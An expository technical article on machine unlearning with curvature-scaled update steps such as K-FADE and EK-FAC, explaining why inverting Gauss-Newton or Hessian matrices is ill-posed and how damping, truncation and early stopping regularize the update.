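# Removing a behaviour from a trained network by inverting curvature, treated as an ill-posed problem

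## How a behaviour is removed with one curvature-scaled step

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it stops showing some behaviour, or stops reflecting some of its training data, without a new training run. Much of the current interest comes from large language models, which are trained on more text than anyone can check. They may reproduce private phone numbers, supply information useful for making weapons, or be affected by text that an adversary planted. Retraining without the offending text is expensive, and often nobody knows which text to leave out.

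Many unlearning methods train the model further to make the unwanted outputs less likely, while trying to preserve its other behaviour. Other methods compute the change to the weights directly, in one step or a few. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example, K-FADE.

The user supplies two sets of examples. The *forget set* holds examples of the behaviour to remove, and the *retain set* holds examples of behaviour to keep. A loss function scores the model on each example. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

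Write g for the gradient on the forget set. Adding a small multiple of g to the weights makes the unwanted outputs less probable, but it also disturbs a good deal else, because the same weights serve many behaviours. The remedy is to multiply g by the inverse of a matrix G that records how strongly the model's outputs on the retain set react to movement in each direction:

δ = αG⁻¹g

Here δ is the weight update and α sets its size. The inverse shrinks the update in directions that the retained outputs are sensitive to and enlarges it in the others.

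### Three curvature matrices

G is a curvature matrix, with one row and one column for every weight. The basic example is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the weights move by δ, the quadratic part of the change in loss is ½δᵀHδ.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue s_i is the stretch factor. Curvature matrices are symmetric, so their eigenvectors are perpendicular and can serve as coordinate axes. Along these axes, applying the inverse divides each component by its eigenvalue, so the update in direction i is δ_i = αg_i/s_i, where g_i is the component of the forget gradient in that direction.

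The Hessian of a neural network can have negative eigenvalues, which makes it a poor measure of sensitivity. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, define it as the Hessian of a partly linearised loss: replace the network by its straight-line approximation around the current weights, keep the loss function as it is, and take second derivatives. The result is

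G = E[JᵀH_zJ]

where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs z with respect to the weights, H_z is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs, and E is an average over the data. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so G has no negative eigenvalues.

The Fisher matrix F describes how a small change δ in the weights affects the model's output distribution. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, is ½δᵀFδ plus smaller terms. F is also the product of the log-probability's gradient and its own transpose, averaged with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For language models that end in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, F and G are the same matrix, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*,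 so G can stand for both.

The "empirical Fisher", a variant of the Fisher information matrix, uses the labels in the data instead of labels drawn from the model. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) concludes that this matrix is not guaranteed to capture useful second-order information.

### Two derivations of one step

Suppose the outputs on the retain set may change by a fixed small amount, and we want the update that raises the forget loss most within that budget. For a small δ the forget loss rises by gᵀδ. The average KL divergence on the retain set is ½δᵀGδ; it has no first-order term because it is zero, its minimum, at δ = 0. The problem is then to maximise gᵀδ subject to δᵀGδ = ε². The method of Lagrange multipliers gives g = 2μGδ for some number μ, so δ must be proportional to G⁻¹g, and the constraint fixes its length:

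δ = εG⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

This step is steepest ascent with distance measured in outputs instead of weights. At the optimum, a small additional change in outputs raises the forget loss by the same amount in every direction. If g has equal components along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, the update is a hundred times longer along the second. K-FADE uses the same normalisation, so a given step size causes roughly the same KL change at every step.

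The retraining derivation begins from a different question: where would the weights have ended up without the forget set? Let L_D be the total loss on all the training data and L_F the part of it that comes from the forget set. Minimise L_D − tL_F. At t = 0 this is the original training problem, and at t = 1 the forget set has dropped out. If θ(t) is the minimiser, the gradient there is zero:

∇L_D(θ(t)) − t∇L_F(θ(t)) = 0

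Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 0 gives Hθ′(0) = g, so θ′(0) = H⁻¹g. Extending this linear approximation to t = 1 gives θ(1) ≈ θ(0) + H⁻¹g, an estimate called an influence function. Replacing H with G gives the same step as before, where α accounts for whether the losses are summed or averaged.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, reach nearly the same formula by another path. They take one Newton step on the loss of the retained data, −B⁻¹∇L_R, where B is the Hessian of that loss alone. At a minimum of the total loss the gradients on the two parts of the data cancel, so ∇L_R = −g and the step becomes +B⁻¹g. If the retained loss is exactly quadratic, the step lands exactly on the retrained weights. (Readers who go to the K-FADE paper will find minus signs in two of the corresponding formulas. Its algorithm adds the step, and plus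 is the right sign.)

The two derivations make very different assumptions. Steepest ascent assumes nothing about how the model was trained, so it applies even if training stopped early or the forget examples were never in the training data. It does need an invertible G and a small step, because both of its approximations get worse as δ grows.

The retraining derivation assumes that the weights minimise the training loss and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, as Koh and Liang (2017) state in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The response to removing the data must also stay nearly linear from t = 0 to t = 1, and replacing H by G requires the network to be nearly linear in its weights near the current point. Neural networks usually violate several of these conditions at once, and McKinney and colleagues offer no guarantee for them.

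The estimate can still be fairly accurate when training has not fully converged. Koh and Liang tested it on a small image classifier with 2,616 weights that had not converged after 500,000 iterations. For each of the 100 most influential training images, they predicted how removing it would change the loss on a test image, then removed it and trained further to measure the actual change. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but a language model has millions of times more weights, and removing a behaviour is a much larger change than removing one image.

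### Suppressing an output and matching a retrained model

The derivations share a formula but have different targets. *Output suppression* means making the outputs in the forget set improbable while changing the model as little as possible elsewhere (*specificity*). *Approximate retraining* means matching a model that never trained on the forget set.

An experiment by Golatkar and colleagues shows that suppressing a behaviour can be very different from matching a network retrained without the relevant data. They retrained a classifier of ten celebrities' faces from scratch, leaving out a hundred images of one celebrity, and it misclassified only 15.3% of those images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the figure was 19.3%. The retrained network got most of the missing images right because it had learned from other images of the same class. A method that drove the error on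 those images to 100% would suppress the behaviour but fail to match the retrained network, and it could make the images more conspicuous to anyone probing the model. When the researchers left out an entire class, the retrained network misclassified every image in it, so the two targets coincided on that measure.

In language models, the choice of target depends on what the developer knows. TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors, suits approximate retraining because the experimenters know exactly which fine-tuning data the model learned the facts from. When a model retrained without the data on a geology author born in Karachi is asked for that author's name, it confidently gives a different one, and an unlearning method has to match that wrong but fluent answer. WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology,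 chemistry and computer security, suits suppression. No one can list all the pretraining text behind such knowledge, so the forget set is a sample of relevant documents, and the retain set can be Wikipedia text regardless of what the model originally trained on.

The target also changes g. McKinney and colleagues use the ordinary training loss when the target is retraining. For suppression, they found a margin works better. The margin compares the model's score for the unwanted token with its combined score for all the others, and its gradient stays useful when the model is very confident.

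### Fitting the matrix into memory

Both derivations take G as given. For a model with seven billion weights, G has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert a matrix also grows with the cube of its width.

An iterative solver can approximate G⁻¹g without constructing G, because it needs only products of G with vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues point out that this often takes thousands of iterations. McKinney and colleagues also object that the products come from small batches of data, so only a fraction of the retain set would constrain the update. Another option is to keep only the diagonal of G, which takes little computation but ignores every interaction between weights. Golatkar and colleagues found the diagonal too crude for a full Newton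 step.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) sits between the two. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training. It first ignores all interactions between layers, which leaves one block of G per layer. A layer's d by m weight matrix W turns m inputs a into d outputs s = Wa. For one example, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to W is the product of two vectors, (Ds)aᵀ, where Ds is the gradient with respect to s. The layer's block of G is the average of products of such gradients, so it involves a and Ds jointly.

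K-FAC then treats a and Ds as statistically independent. The average splits in two:

G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[(Ds)(Ds)ᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of A with that entry times S. A is only m by m and S only d by d. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so a program can invert A and S separately and never has to build the large matrix A ⊗ S. It arranges the layer's part of the forget gradient as a d by m matrix V and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

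K-FAC's main weakness is its eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue of A ⊗ S is a product of one eigenvalue of A and one of S, so d + m numbers determine all dm of them. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) introduces EK-FAC, an eigenvalue-corrected version that keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the eigenvalues again. It makes another pass over the data, expresses each gradient in the eigenvector coordinates, and uses the average square of each component as the new eigenvalue. To apply the inverse, EK-FAC rotates the forget gradient into those coordinates, divides each component by its measured eigenvalue, and rotates the result back.

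The memory for one layer, with d = 4,000 and m = 16,000 as an illustration, comes to:

| What the program stores | Entries | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | dm | 64 million |
| Exact block of G | (dm)² | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| K-FAC | d² + m² | 272 million |
| EK-FAC | d² + m² + dm | 336 million |

EK-FAC thus needs about five times as much memory as the layer's weights, which is a lot but feasible. Grosse and colleagues ran a version of it on models of up to 52 billion parameters, applying it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, the feed-forward part of each block. K-FADE also changes only the weights in these layers.

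George and colleagues proved that EK-FAC is at least as close to G as K-FAC is, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. They warned that this does not guarantee a better estimate of G⁻¹g. A negligible error in a small eigenvalue becomes large when we divide by that eigenvalue.

### Origins, and the open question

Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, where they measured how much a single observation could move an estimate. Frank Hampel's 1974 paper is the usual reference, and Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg later made influence functions a practical tool for regression. Koh and Liang brought the method to neural networks. Golatkar and colleagues applied it to forgetting, although for deep networks they replaced the Newton step with noise added to the weights and shaped by the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Current methods still use these papers'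 formulas, but the original experiments, including one of Cook and Weisberg's with 24 observations and 10 parameters, used models far smaller than those developers now want to edit.

G is nearly singular because some of its eigenvalues are too close to zero to divide by, so methods that work in practice alter the inverse before using it. Most often they add a small number λ to every eigenvalue, called damping. Koh and Liang did this for their unconverged network. McKinney and colleagues do it with values of λ from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁸, and *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) does it specifically to guarantee that an inverse exists.

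Stabilising the inverse may do more than fix a numerical problem. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested how well influence functions predict the outputs of models retrained on parts of the data. In one setting, raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled the score. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite earlier work showing that the standard ways of stabilising the inverse shift the target away from the retraining effect that the formula was meant to estimate. If stabilisation can change which training examples seem responsible for a behaviour, it may also change which behaviour an update removes. It would then be unclear how much of the result comes from the forget and retain sets and how much from the method used to stabilise the inverse.

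## Why inverting the curvature is an ill-posed problem

With the step size α set to 1, the inverse-curvature step is the solution δ of the linear system Gδ = g. For a trained network, the solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change a great deal when g changes a little. Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed only if it has none of these faults.

### Hadamard's three conditions

*Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Clason, 2020) gives Hadamard's conditions for linear equations. A solution must exist for every right-hand side, be unique, and depend continuously on the right-hand side. A problem that violates any of these conditions is *ill-posed*.

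In the eigenvector coordinates of G, the system splits into one equation per direction, s_iδ_i = g_i. If an eigenvalue s_i is zero but g_i is not, no δ_i satisfies the equation and existence fails. The directions with zero eigenvalues span the *null space* of G, so a solution exists only if g has no component there.

Solutions are not unique when the curvature has a null space, because adding a null-space move to one solution gives another. Neural networks usually have a null space. For example, a hidden unit with a ReLU activation passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output of the network unchanged. A small rescaling of this kind therefore has zero Gauss-Newton curvature, whatever the data.

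*Depth, Not Data* (2026) counts the zero eigenvalues in a simplified case, a stack of linear layers with no activations. If the network has d₀ inputs and d_L outputs and each layer's matrix has rank r, the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian has r(d₀ + d_L − r) nonzero eigenvalues, however many layers there are. For example, four layers of 100 by 100 weights with r = 10 contain 40,000 weights, but at most 1,900 directions have any curvature.

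In approximate retraining, the target itself may not be unique. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that the theorem behind influence functions needs an invertible Hessian to guarantee a single retrained minimum near the current weights. Without that guarantee, there may be a continuous set of equally good retrained models. Actual retraining is not very repeatable either. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the measured effect of leaving out one example depends heavily on the randomness of the training run.

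Stability is easiest to see in a small example. Let G have eigenvalues 1, 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, and let g = (1, 0.1, 0.001).

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue s_i | 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| Forget gradient g_i | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Update δ_i = g_i/s_i | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Change in δ_i if g_i is off by 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |

An error of 0.0001 in the last entry of g is 0.01% of the length of g, but it changes δ by 100, or about 10% of the length of δ. Errors in G can have a larger effect. If the estimate of the third eigenvalue is off by one millionth, it may be 2 × 10⁻⁶, which halves the third entry of δ, or zero, which leaves no solution.

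The system in the table is, strictly speaking, *ill-conditioned* rather than ill-posed. In finite dimensions every linear map is continuous, so a matrix with no zero eigenvalue passes all three of Hadamard's tests. The solution is unique, but small errors in g can change it greatly. The usual measure of this is the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, both in absolute value. It is the largest factor by which a relative error in g can grow when we solve for δ. In the example it is a million, although the relative error above grew only about a thousandfold because δ already had a large component in the third direction. With g = (1, 0, 0), the same error would change δ from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 100), the full millionfold growth.

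The theory of ill-posed problems still applies, for two reasons. First, continuity in finite dimensions guarantees only that some bound on the error exists. Clason notes that such bounds can depend on the dimension and become useless as it grows, and G may have billions of dimensions. Second, solving an ill-posed problem on a computer always involves a finite matrix too. *The Image Deblurring Problem* (2022) calls these "discrete" ill-posed problems, in which the singular values (for a symmetric matrix, the absolute eigenvalues) fall to zero without a large gap. The singular values of its deblurring matrix span about thirteen orders of magnitude. With ordinary measurement noise, the smallest of these can't be distinguished from zero, so the difference between ill-conditioned and ill-posed has little practical effect.

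### The spectra of trained networks

*Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* reports a condition number of 1.88 × 10¹³ for the Hessian of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Solving a system with such a matrix loses about 13 of the 16 decimal digits that double-precision arithmetic carries. Damping with λ = 0.01 reduces the condition number to 49,735, far below the paper's limit of 10⁸ for reliable inversion.

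That improvement in the condition number is real, but it mostly reflects the size of λ. Damping changes it to (s_max + λ)/(s_min + λ), which is close to s_max/λ once λ is much larger than the smallest eigenvalue. The paper's figures fit this formula at every λ from 10⁻⁵ to 1, with a largest eigenvalue of about 498. The low condition number shows that the division is numerically safe, but not whether the directions with small eigenvalues matter for the behaviour.

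Most measured spectra have a few large eigenvalues, called outliers, and many near zero, called the bulk. For a ResNet-50 image classifier, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight outliers between 20.5 and 828.6 and a bulk with a median of 0.0134. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) measured a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model distilled from DeepSeek. Computing all 70 billion eigenvalues is infeasible, so Granziol used the Lanczos method, which multiplies a random vector by the Hessian several times and returns a few representative eigenvalues. Each has a weight that estimates the share of all directions with eigenvalues near it.

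On Wikipedia text, one value of 0.0145 had a weight of 1 to four decimal places. The other nine ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000 and had a combined weight below 10⁻⁹, or roughly 50 of the model's 70 billion directions. On news text, the central value was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. These figures are rough because they come from ten multiplications or fewer and a single random vector, but almost all of the model's directions would be in the bulk even if the figures were far off.

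Granziol could not tell whether the bulk is exactly zero or only close to it, because the value from the news text is only about ten times the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. The paper leaves open whether the Hessian really has low rank or "just has very many nearly flat directions". It is therefore unresolved, for a real language model, whether inverting the curvature is an ill-posed problem or an ill-conditioned one.

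The large negative eigenvalues are a separate difficulty because dividing by one reverses the update in that direction, so a step meant to raise the forget loss would lower it. Some negative eigenvalues come from measuring on too little data. Granziol studied Pythia, a family of open language models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and found that the 12-billion-parameter model's negative eigenvalues disappeared with larger samples from the Pile but remained on other text. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model of 120 billion parameters, though they call the plot only indicative because the training data are unknown. Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, found both the mass of eigenvalues around zero and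 the negative eigenvalues in a Llama-2 model on TOFU. They also found that the rank of the Hessian fell as training converged in a small image classifier, so longer training made the inversion harder.

The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but it still has a bulk of eigenvalues near zero. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) traces the clusters of Hessian eigenvalues to a nearby, highly symmetric version of the network whose Hessian has exact zeros and repeated eigenvalues. Arjevani also shows that the same mechanism produces similar clusters in the Gauss-Newton matrix.

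How much can be recovered depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. Clason calls a problem moderately ill-posed if they fall like a power of their rank, and exponentially ill-posed if they fall at least exponentially, in which case one can generally expect only a very rough solution. Measurements on networks differ. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, report a power law in well-trained image and language models, while *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) shows exponential decay in a Gauss-Newton matrix. These are different matrices, so both results may be right. The Gauss-Newton case is less hopeful, and it is the closer of the two to current unlearning methods.

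A gap in the spectrum just above zero would make it obvious which directions to leave out of the inversion. *Perturbation-Based Regularization for Signal Estimation in Linear Discrete Ill-posed Problems* (2016) distinguishes matrices that merely lack full rank, whose singular values drop abruptly to zero, from ill-posed ones, whose singular values decay gradually to zero. The clear gap in network spectra doesn't help here, because it separates the outliers from the bulk rather than the bulk from zero.

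### The Picard condition

Small eigenvalues cause trouble only if the components of g along their eigenvectors are large by comparison. In infinite dimensions, a solution exists only if the sum of all the (g_i/s_i)² is finite, which is the Picard condition. For a finite matrix with no zero eigenvalues, the sum is always finite, so numerical analysts use a discrete version, which requires the components g_i to shrink faster than the eigenvalues. If they do, the true solution has only small components in the unstable directions, and a regularizer can suppress those directions with little loss of accuracy.

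In the example, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of a million from the first direction to the third, but the components of g fall by a factor of only a thousand. The condition therefore fails, and the components of δ grow from the first direction to the third instead of shrinking.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* cites a finding that gradients concentrate strongly in the outlier directions. This does not prevent δ from lying almost entirely in another direction. In the example, 99% of the squared length of g lies in the first direction, but 99.99% of the squared length of δ lies in the third.

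There is reason to expect the condition to fail. When G equals the Fisher matrix, s_i is the average squared component of a single example's gradient in direction i. A typical example's component is therefore about √s_i, which shrinks more slowly than s_i. The g in the worked example follows exactly this pattern. The gradient of a forget set that resembles the data used to compute G may do the same, unless the per-example gradients largely cancel in the flat directions. Checking the condition for a real model would require the components of its forget gradient as well as the eigenvalues, and the spectra above contain only the eigenvalues.

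Noise makes the problem worse because it does not satisfy the Picard condition. *The Regularization Theory of the Krylov Iterative Solvers* (2016) uses the standard model, white noise, which has about the same size in every direction. As s_i decreases, the true component eventually drops below the noise, and below that point g_i/s_i is mostly amplified noise.

### Errors in the gradient and in the matrix

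For an unlearning update, the errors come from at least five places.

The forget set is a finite sample of the behaviour, and another sample would give a somewhat different g. Unlike white noise, this sampling noise is smaller in directions where s_i is small. If single-example gradients vary by about √s_i in direction i, their average over n independent examples varies by about √(s_i/n). With 100 examples, the errors in g in the worked example are about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001, which produce errors in δ of about 0.1, 1 and 100. An error of 0.0001 in the last entry of g is therefore realistic for a forget set of this size.

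That error of 100 in the weights has little effect on the outputs by itself. It adds 100² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01 to δᵀGδ, the same amount as the much smaller errors in the other two directions. But k noisy directions together add k/n, which is large when there are thousands of examples and millions of directions. G also measures changes in the outputs only on the data used to compute it, so a move of 100 units may change the model a good deal on other kinds of input.

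The curvature is also estimated from a sample. A layer's exact block, estimated from N sampled gradients, has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, so all other directions look flat whatever their true curvature. The sample limits the rank of K-FAC's factors in the same way. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) computes a matrix from a layer's inputs that matches K-FAC's A up to a constant, and its sample of 50 prompts limits the rank to about 2,919. Noise can even change the sign of small eigenvalues. *Hessian Surgery* attributes an eigenvalue of −1.1 in its ResNet-50 to estimation from batches of 128 images.

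Granziol and Juarev offer some evidence that sampling matters less than this suggests. When they used thirty times as much data on a Pythia model of 160 million parameters, the spectrum hardly changed. However, the overall distribution of eigenvalues can stay the same while the directions in the bulk change, and the update depends on those directions.

K-FAC adds errors that no amount of data removes, as Kreer and colleagues stress. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested K-FAC's approximations one at a time. In small networks trained on 8-by-8-pixel digit images, K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the error, and better approximations consistently gave better influence scores. But Sindlinger and colleagues, working with GPT-2-type language models and compressed gradients, saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction. This may be partly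 because EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions, so it cannot correct errors in them.

Ignoring interactions between layers may cause large errors in curvature estimates for language models. Granziol and Juarev multiplied random vectors by the full Hessian of Qwen-0.6B, a small language model, and by a version without the cross-layer blocks. The results differed by 94% of the full product's length on average. In a coding model of 1.3 billion parameters after fine-tuning, the two products pointed in almost unrelated directions. These tests used the Hessian, though, not the Gauss-Newton matrix. Hong and colleagues explain that in a ReLU network the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton omits lies entirely in the cross-layer blocks. K-FAC does not approximate that part, so the 94% figure probably overstates K-FAC's error in approximating G.

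Incomplete training affects only approximate retraining, because steepest ascent does not assume that training reached a minimum. If training stopped early and left a gradient r, the Newton step on the retained data becomes B⁻¹(g − r), where B is the Hessian of the retained loss. B⁻¹ then amplifies r as it would any other error in g.

Linearization error, unlike the other four, grows faster than the step. Both derivations assume that the gradient changes linearly as the weights move. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gradient after a step δ can differ from the linear prediction by up to ½L‖δ‖², so doubling the step can quadruple the error. In the example, the third direction contributes 1,000,000 to ‖δ‖², while the other two together contribute 101. The direction in which the answer is least reliable therefore also moves the model furthest from where the formula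 holds. Bui and colleagues blame such overly large updates for the poor results of Newton unlearning.

### Fitting the matrix with or without the forget set

Hadamard's existence condition depends on which data go into G. Suppose G is the exact Gauss-Newton matrix of all the training data, including the forget set, and let v be a direction in its null space. Then

0 = vᵀGv = E[(Jv)ᵀH_z(Jv)]

where Jv is the change in an example's outputs per unit of movement along v. No term in the average can be negative, so every term is zero. With squared error, this means that a small move along v leaves the outputs unchanged on every training example. With a softmax, it may also add the same constant to all of an example's scores, which does not affect the probabilities. Either way the loss on the forget examples stays the same to first order, so g has no component along v.

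This holds for every v in the null space, so g lies in the *range* of G, the set of vectors that G can produce, and the system is *consistent*. If G has a null space, the system has many solutions, but only one is shortest. The pseudo-inverse of G gives this minimum-norm solution, which sets δ_i = g_i/s_i where s_i is positive and δ_i = 0 elsewhere. Small positive eigenvalues still make the solution unstable.

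K-FADE fits G on the retain set only. Moving along a null-space direction v then leaves the retained outputs unchanged, but it may change the outputs on the forget examples, which were not used to fit G. The forget gradient g can therefore have a component g_N in the null space of G. If g_N is nonzero, no δ satisfies Gδ = g, because Gδ has no null-space component, and the system is *inconsistent*.

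If the third eigenvalue in the example is exactly zero, the third equation becomes 0 × δ₃ = 0.001, which has no solution. The pseudo-inverse sets δ₃ to zero and returns δ = (1, 10, 0). Steepest ascent instead takes an infinitely long step in the third direction, because moving that way raises the forget loss without changing the retained outputs, as measured by G. When the eigenvalue was 10⁻⁶, δ₃ was 1,000. An arbitrarily small change in G can therefore switch δ₃ between zero and a huge number.

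For unlearning, g_N is also the most attractive part of the gradient, because it affects the behaviour to be removed and, to second order, has no effect on the retain set. Whether it is safe to use depends on what the retain set leaves out. If the retain set is Wikipedia text, changing the weights along a direction with zero curvature might affect only the unwanted behaviour, or it might affect how the network handles computer code.

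The system can be consistent even without the forget set in one case that matters for approximate retraining. If the weights exactly minimise the total training loss and the retain set contains all the remaining data, the forget gradient g is minus the gradient on the retained data. By the argument above, g then lies in the range of the retained data's own G. Large language models rarely meet these conditions, because training usually stops before a minimum and the retain set seldom contains all the remaining data.

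K-FAC can hide the inconsistency. For a layer with 4,000 outputs and 16,000 inputs, the exact curvature block estimated from 3,000 sampled gradients has at most 3,000 nonzero eigenvalues out of 64 million. K-FAC's two factors can each have rank 3,000, in which case their Kronecker product has nine million nonzero eigenvalues. Most of these come from the independence assumption, not from any measured response of the outputs. Where g_N lies along the corresponding eigenvectors, the program still finds a solution, but it does so by dividing g_N by eigenvalues introduced by the approximation.

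## What damping, truncation and clipping do to the update

In the eigenvector coordinates of G, the unregularized update is δ_i = g_i/s_i. Damping, truncation and early stopping all leave the eigenvectors alone and multiply each component by a number f_i between 0 and 1:

δ_i = f_i g_i/s_i

*Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) calls f_i a *filter factor*. A factor of 1 leaves the inverse's component unchanged, and a factor of 0 discards it. The regularizer is a rule for how f_i depends on s_i. Clason and *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) call such a rule a regularizing filter if the multiplier f_i/s_i stays bounded at any fixed strength and approaches 1/s_i as the strength goes to zero. The first condition limits how much an error in g can grow, and the second ensures that the rule would return the true inverse if the data were exact and we turned the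 regularizer off.

### Damping and truncation

Damping solves (G + λI)δ = g, which gives

δ_i = g_i/(s_i + λ), with f_i = s_i/(s_i + λ)

The factor is close to 1 when s_i is much larger than λ, exactly one half when they are equal, and about s_i/λ when s_i is much smaller.

The damping strength λ changes the update's direction as well as its length. In the worked example, the eigenvalues are 1, 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, and g is (1, 0.1, 0.001). The unregularized update is (1, 10, 1,000), which lies almost entirely in the third direction. Damping with λ = 10⁻³ gives about (1, 9.1, 1), which lies mostly in the second direction. Damping with λ = 0.1 gives about (0.91, 0.91, 0.01), which is split almost equally between the first and second.

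The damped answer is also stable. With λ = 10⁻³, the error of 0.0001 in the last entry of g changes δ by 0.1 instead of 100, and no error can grow by more than a factor of 1/λ. If the third eigenvalue is really zero, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, the third component changes by about 0.1%. But damping biases the update. If the component of 1,000 was correct, the damped update loses 99.9% of it. The formula cannot separate signal from noise in a flat direction, because f_i depends only on the eigenvalue.

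Truncation sets f_i = 1 for eigenvalues above a threshold and f_i = 0 for those below it. With a threshold of 10⁻³, the example gives (1, 10, 0). The second component keeps its full size, whereas damping removed 9% of it. The weakness of truncation is the jump at the threshold, where a component of g is multiplied by almost a thousand if its eigenvalue is just above 10⁻³ and by zero if it is just below. Network spectra have no gap near zero, so many eigenvalues may lie close to any threshold, and small errors in estimating them then determine which directions truncation keeps.

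The pseudo-inverse is truncation with the threshold at zero. It removes eigenvalues that are exactly zero but still inverts one of 10⁻⁶, so in the example it returns the unregularized update (1, 10, 1,000). Bui and colleagues say this is why the pseudo-inverse doesn't fix Newton unlearning, and they note that too small a λ fails in the same way.

Truncation needs the eigenvectors, which are impractical to compute for a large matrix, but EK-FAC supplies approximate ones. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, used them to test what the small eigenvalues contribute. They computed influence functions for small classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing images, with λ = 10⁻⁴, keeping only the directions with eigenvalues above a cutoff that they lowered in steps from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. The fewer low-curvature directions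 they kept, the worse the scores predicted the outputs of retrained models. In these networks, the low-curvature directions held useful information that truncation would have removed. The test measured agreement with retraining, so it doesn't show whether those directions help or harm output suppression.

### Early stopping and the truncated Neumann series

An iterative solver can also regularize, simply by stopping before it has finished. Start from δ = 0 and repeat

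δ ← δ + η(g − Gδ)

This is gradient descent with step size η on the quadratic ½δᵀGδ − gᵀδ, whose minimum is the solution of Gδ = g. Each step multiplies the remaining error in direction i by 1 − ηs_i. After k steps the filter factor is therefore

f_i = 1 − (1 − ηs_i)^k

The iteration converges if η is below 2/s_max. With η = 1 in the example, the first component is exact after one step, the second is within 5% of its final value after about 300 steps, and the third needs a million steps to reach 63% of its final value. Stopping after 10 steps gives (1, 0.96, 0.01), and stopping after 1,000 gives (1, 10, 1).

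Those results are close to the damped updates with λ = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻³. In general, early stopping after k steps approximates damping with λ = 1/(ηk). When ηks_i is small, both the early-stopped factor f_i and the damping factor s_i/(s_i + λ) are about ηks_i. When ηks_i is large, both approach 1. In between, for very small steps, f_i becomes 1 − exp(−s_i/λ), which exceeds the damping factor by at most 30%.

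In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compared early-stopped gradient descent, with infinitesimal steps, to damping in a least-squares problem, which statisticians call ridge regression. They proved that, with the strengths matched as above, the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, whatever the stopping time.

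The same filter appears in LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang used for influence functions. It relies on the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …:

G⁻¹ = η[I + (I − ηG) + (I − ηG)² + …]

A program has to cut the series off. Summing the first k terms in direction i gives

η[1 + (1 − ηs_i) + … + (1 − ηs_i)^(k−1)] = [1 − (1 − ηs_i)^k]/s_i

This is the early-stopping filter divided by s_i, so a truncated Neumann series acts as damping even if the user never set a λ. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that, if the user did set one, stopping after k terms is roughly equivalent to replacing λ with λ + 1/(ηk). LiSSA estimates G from a new small batch of data at each iteration, which adds noise but leaves the average unchanged.

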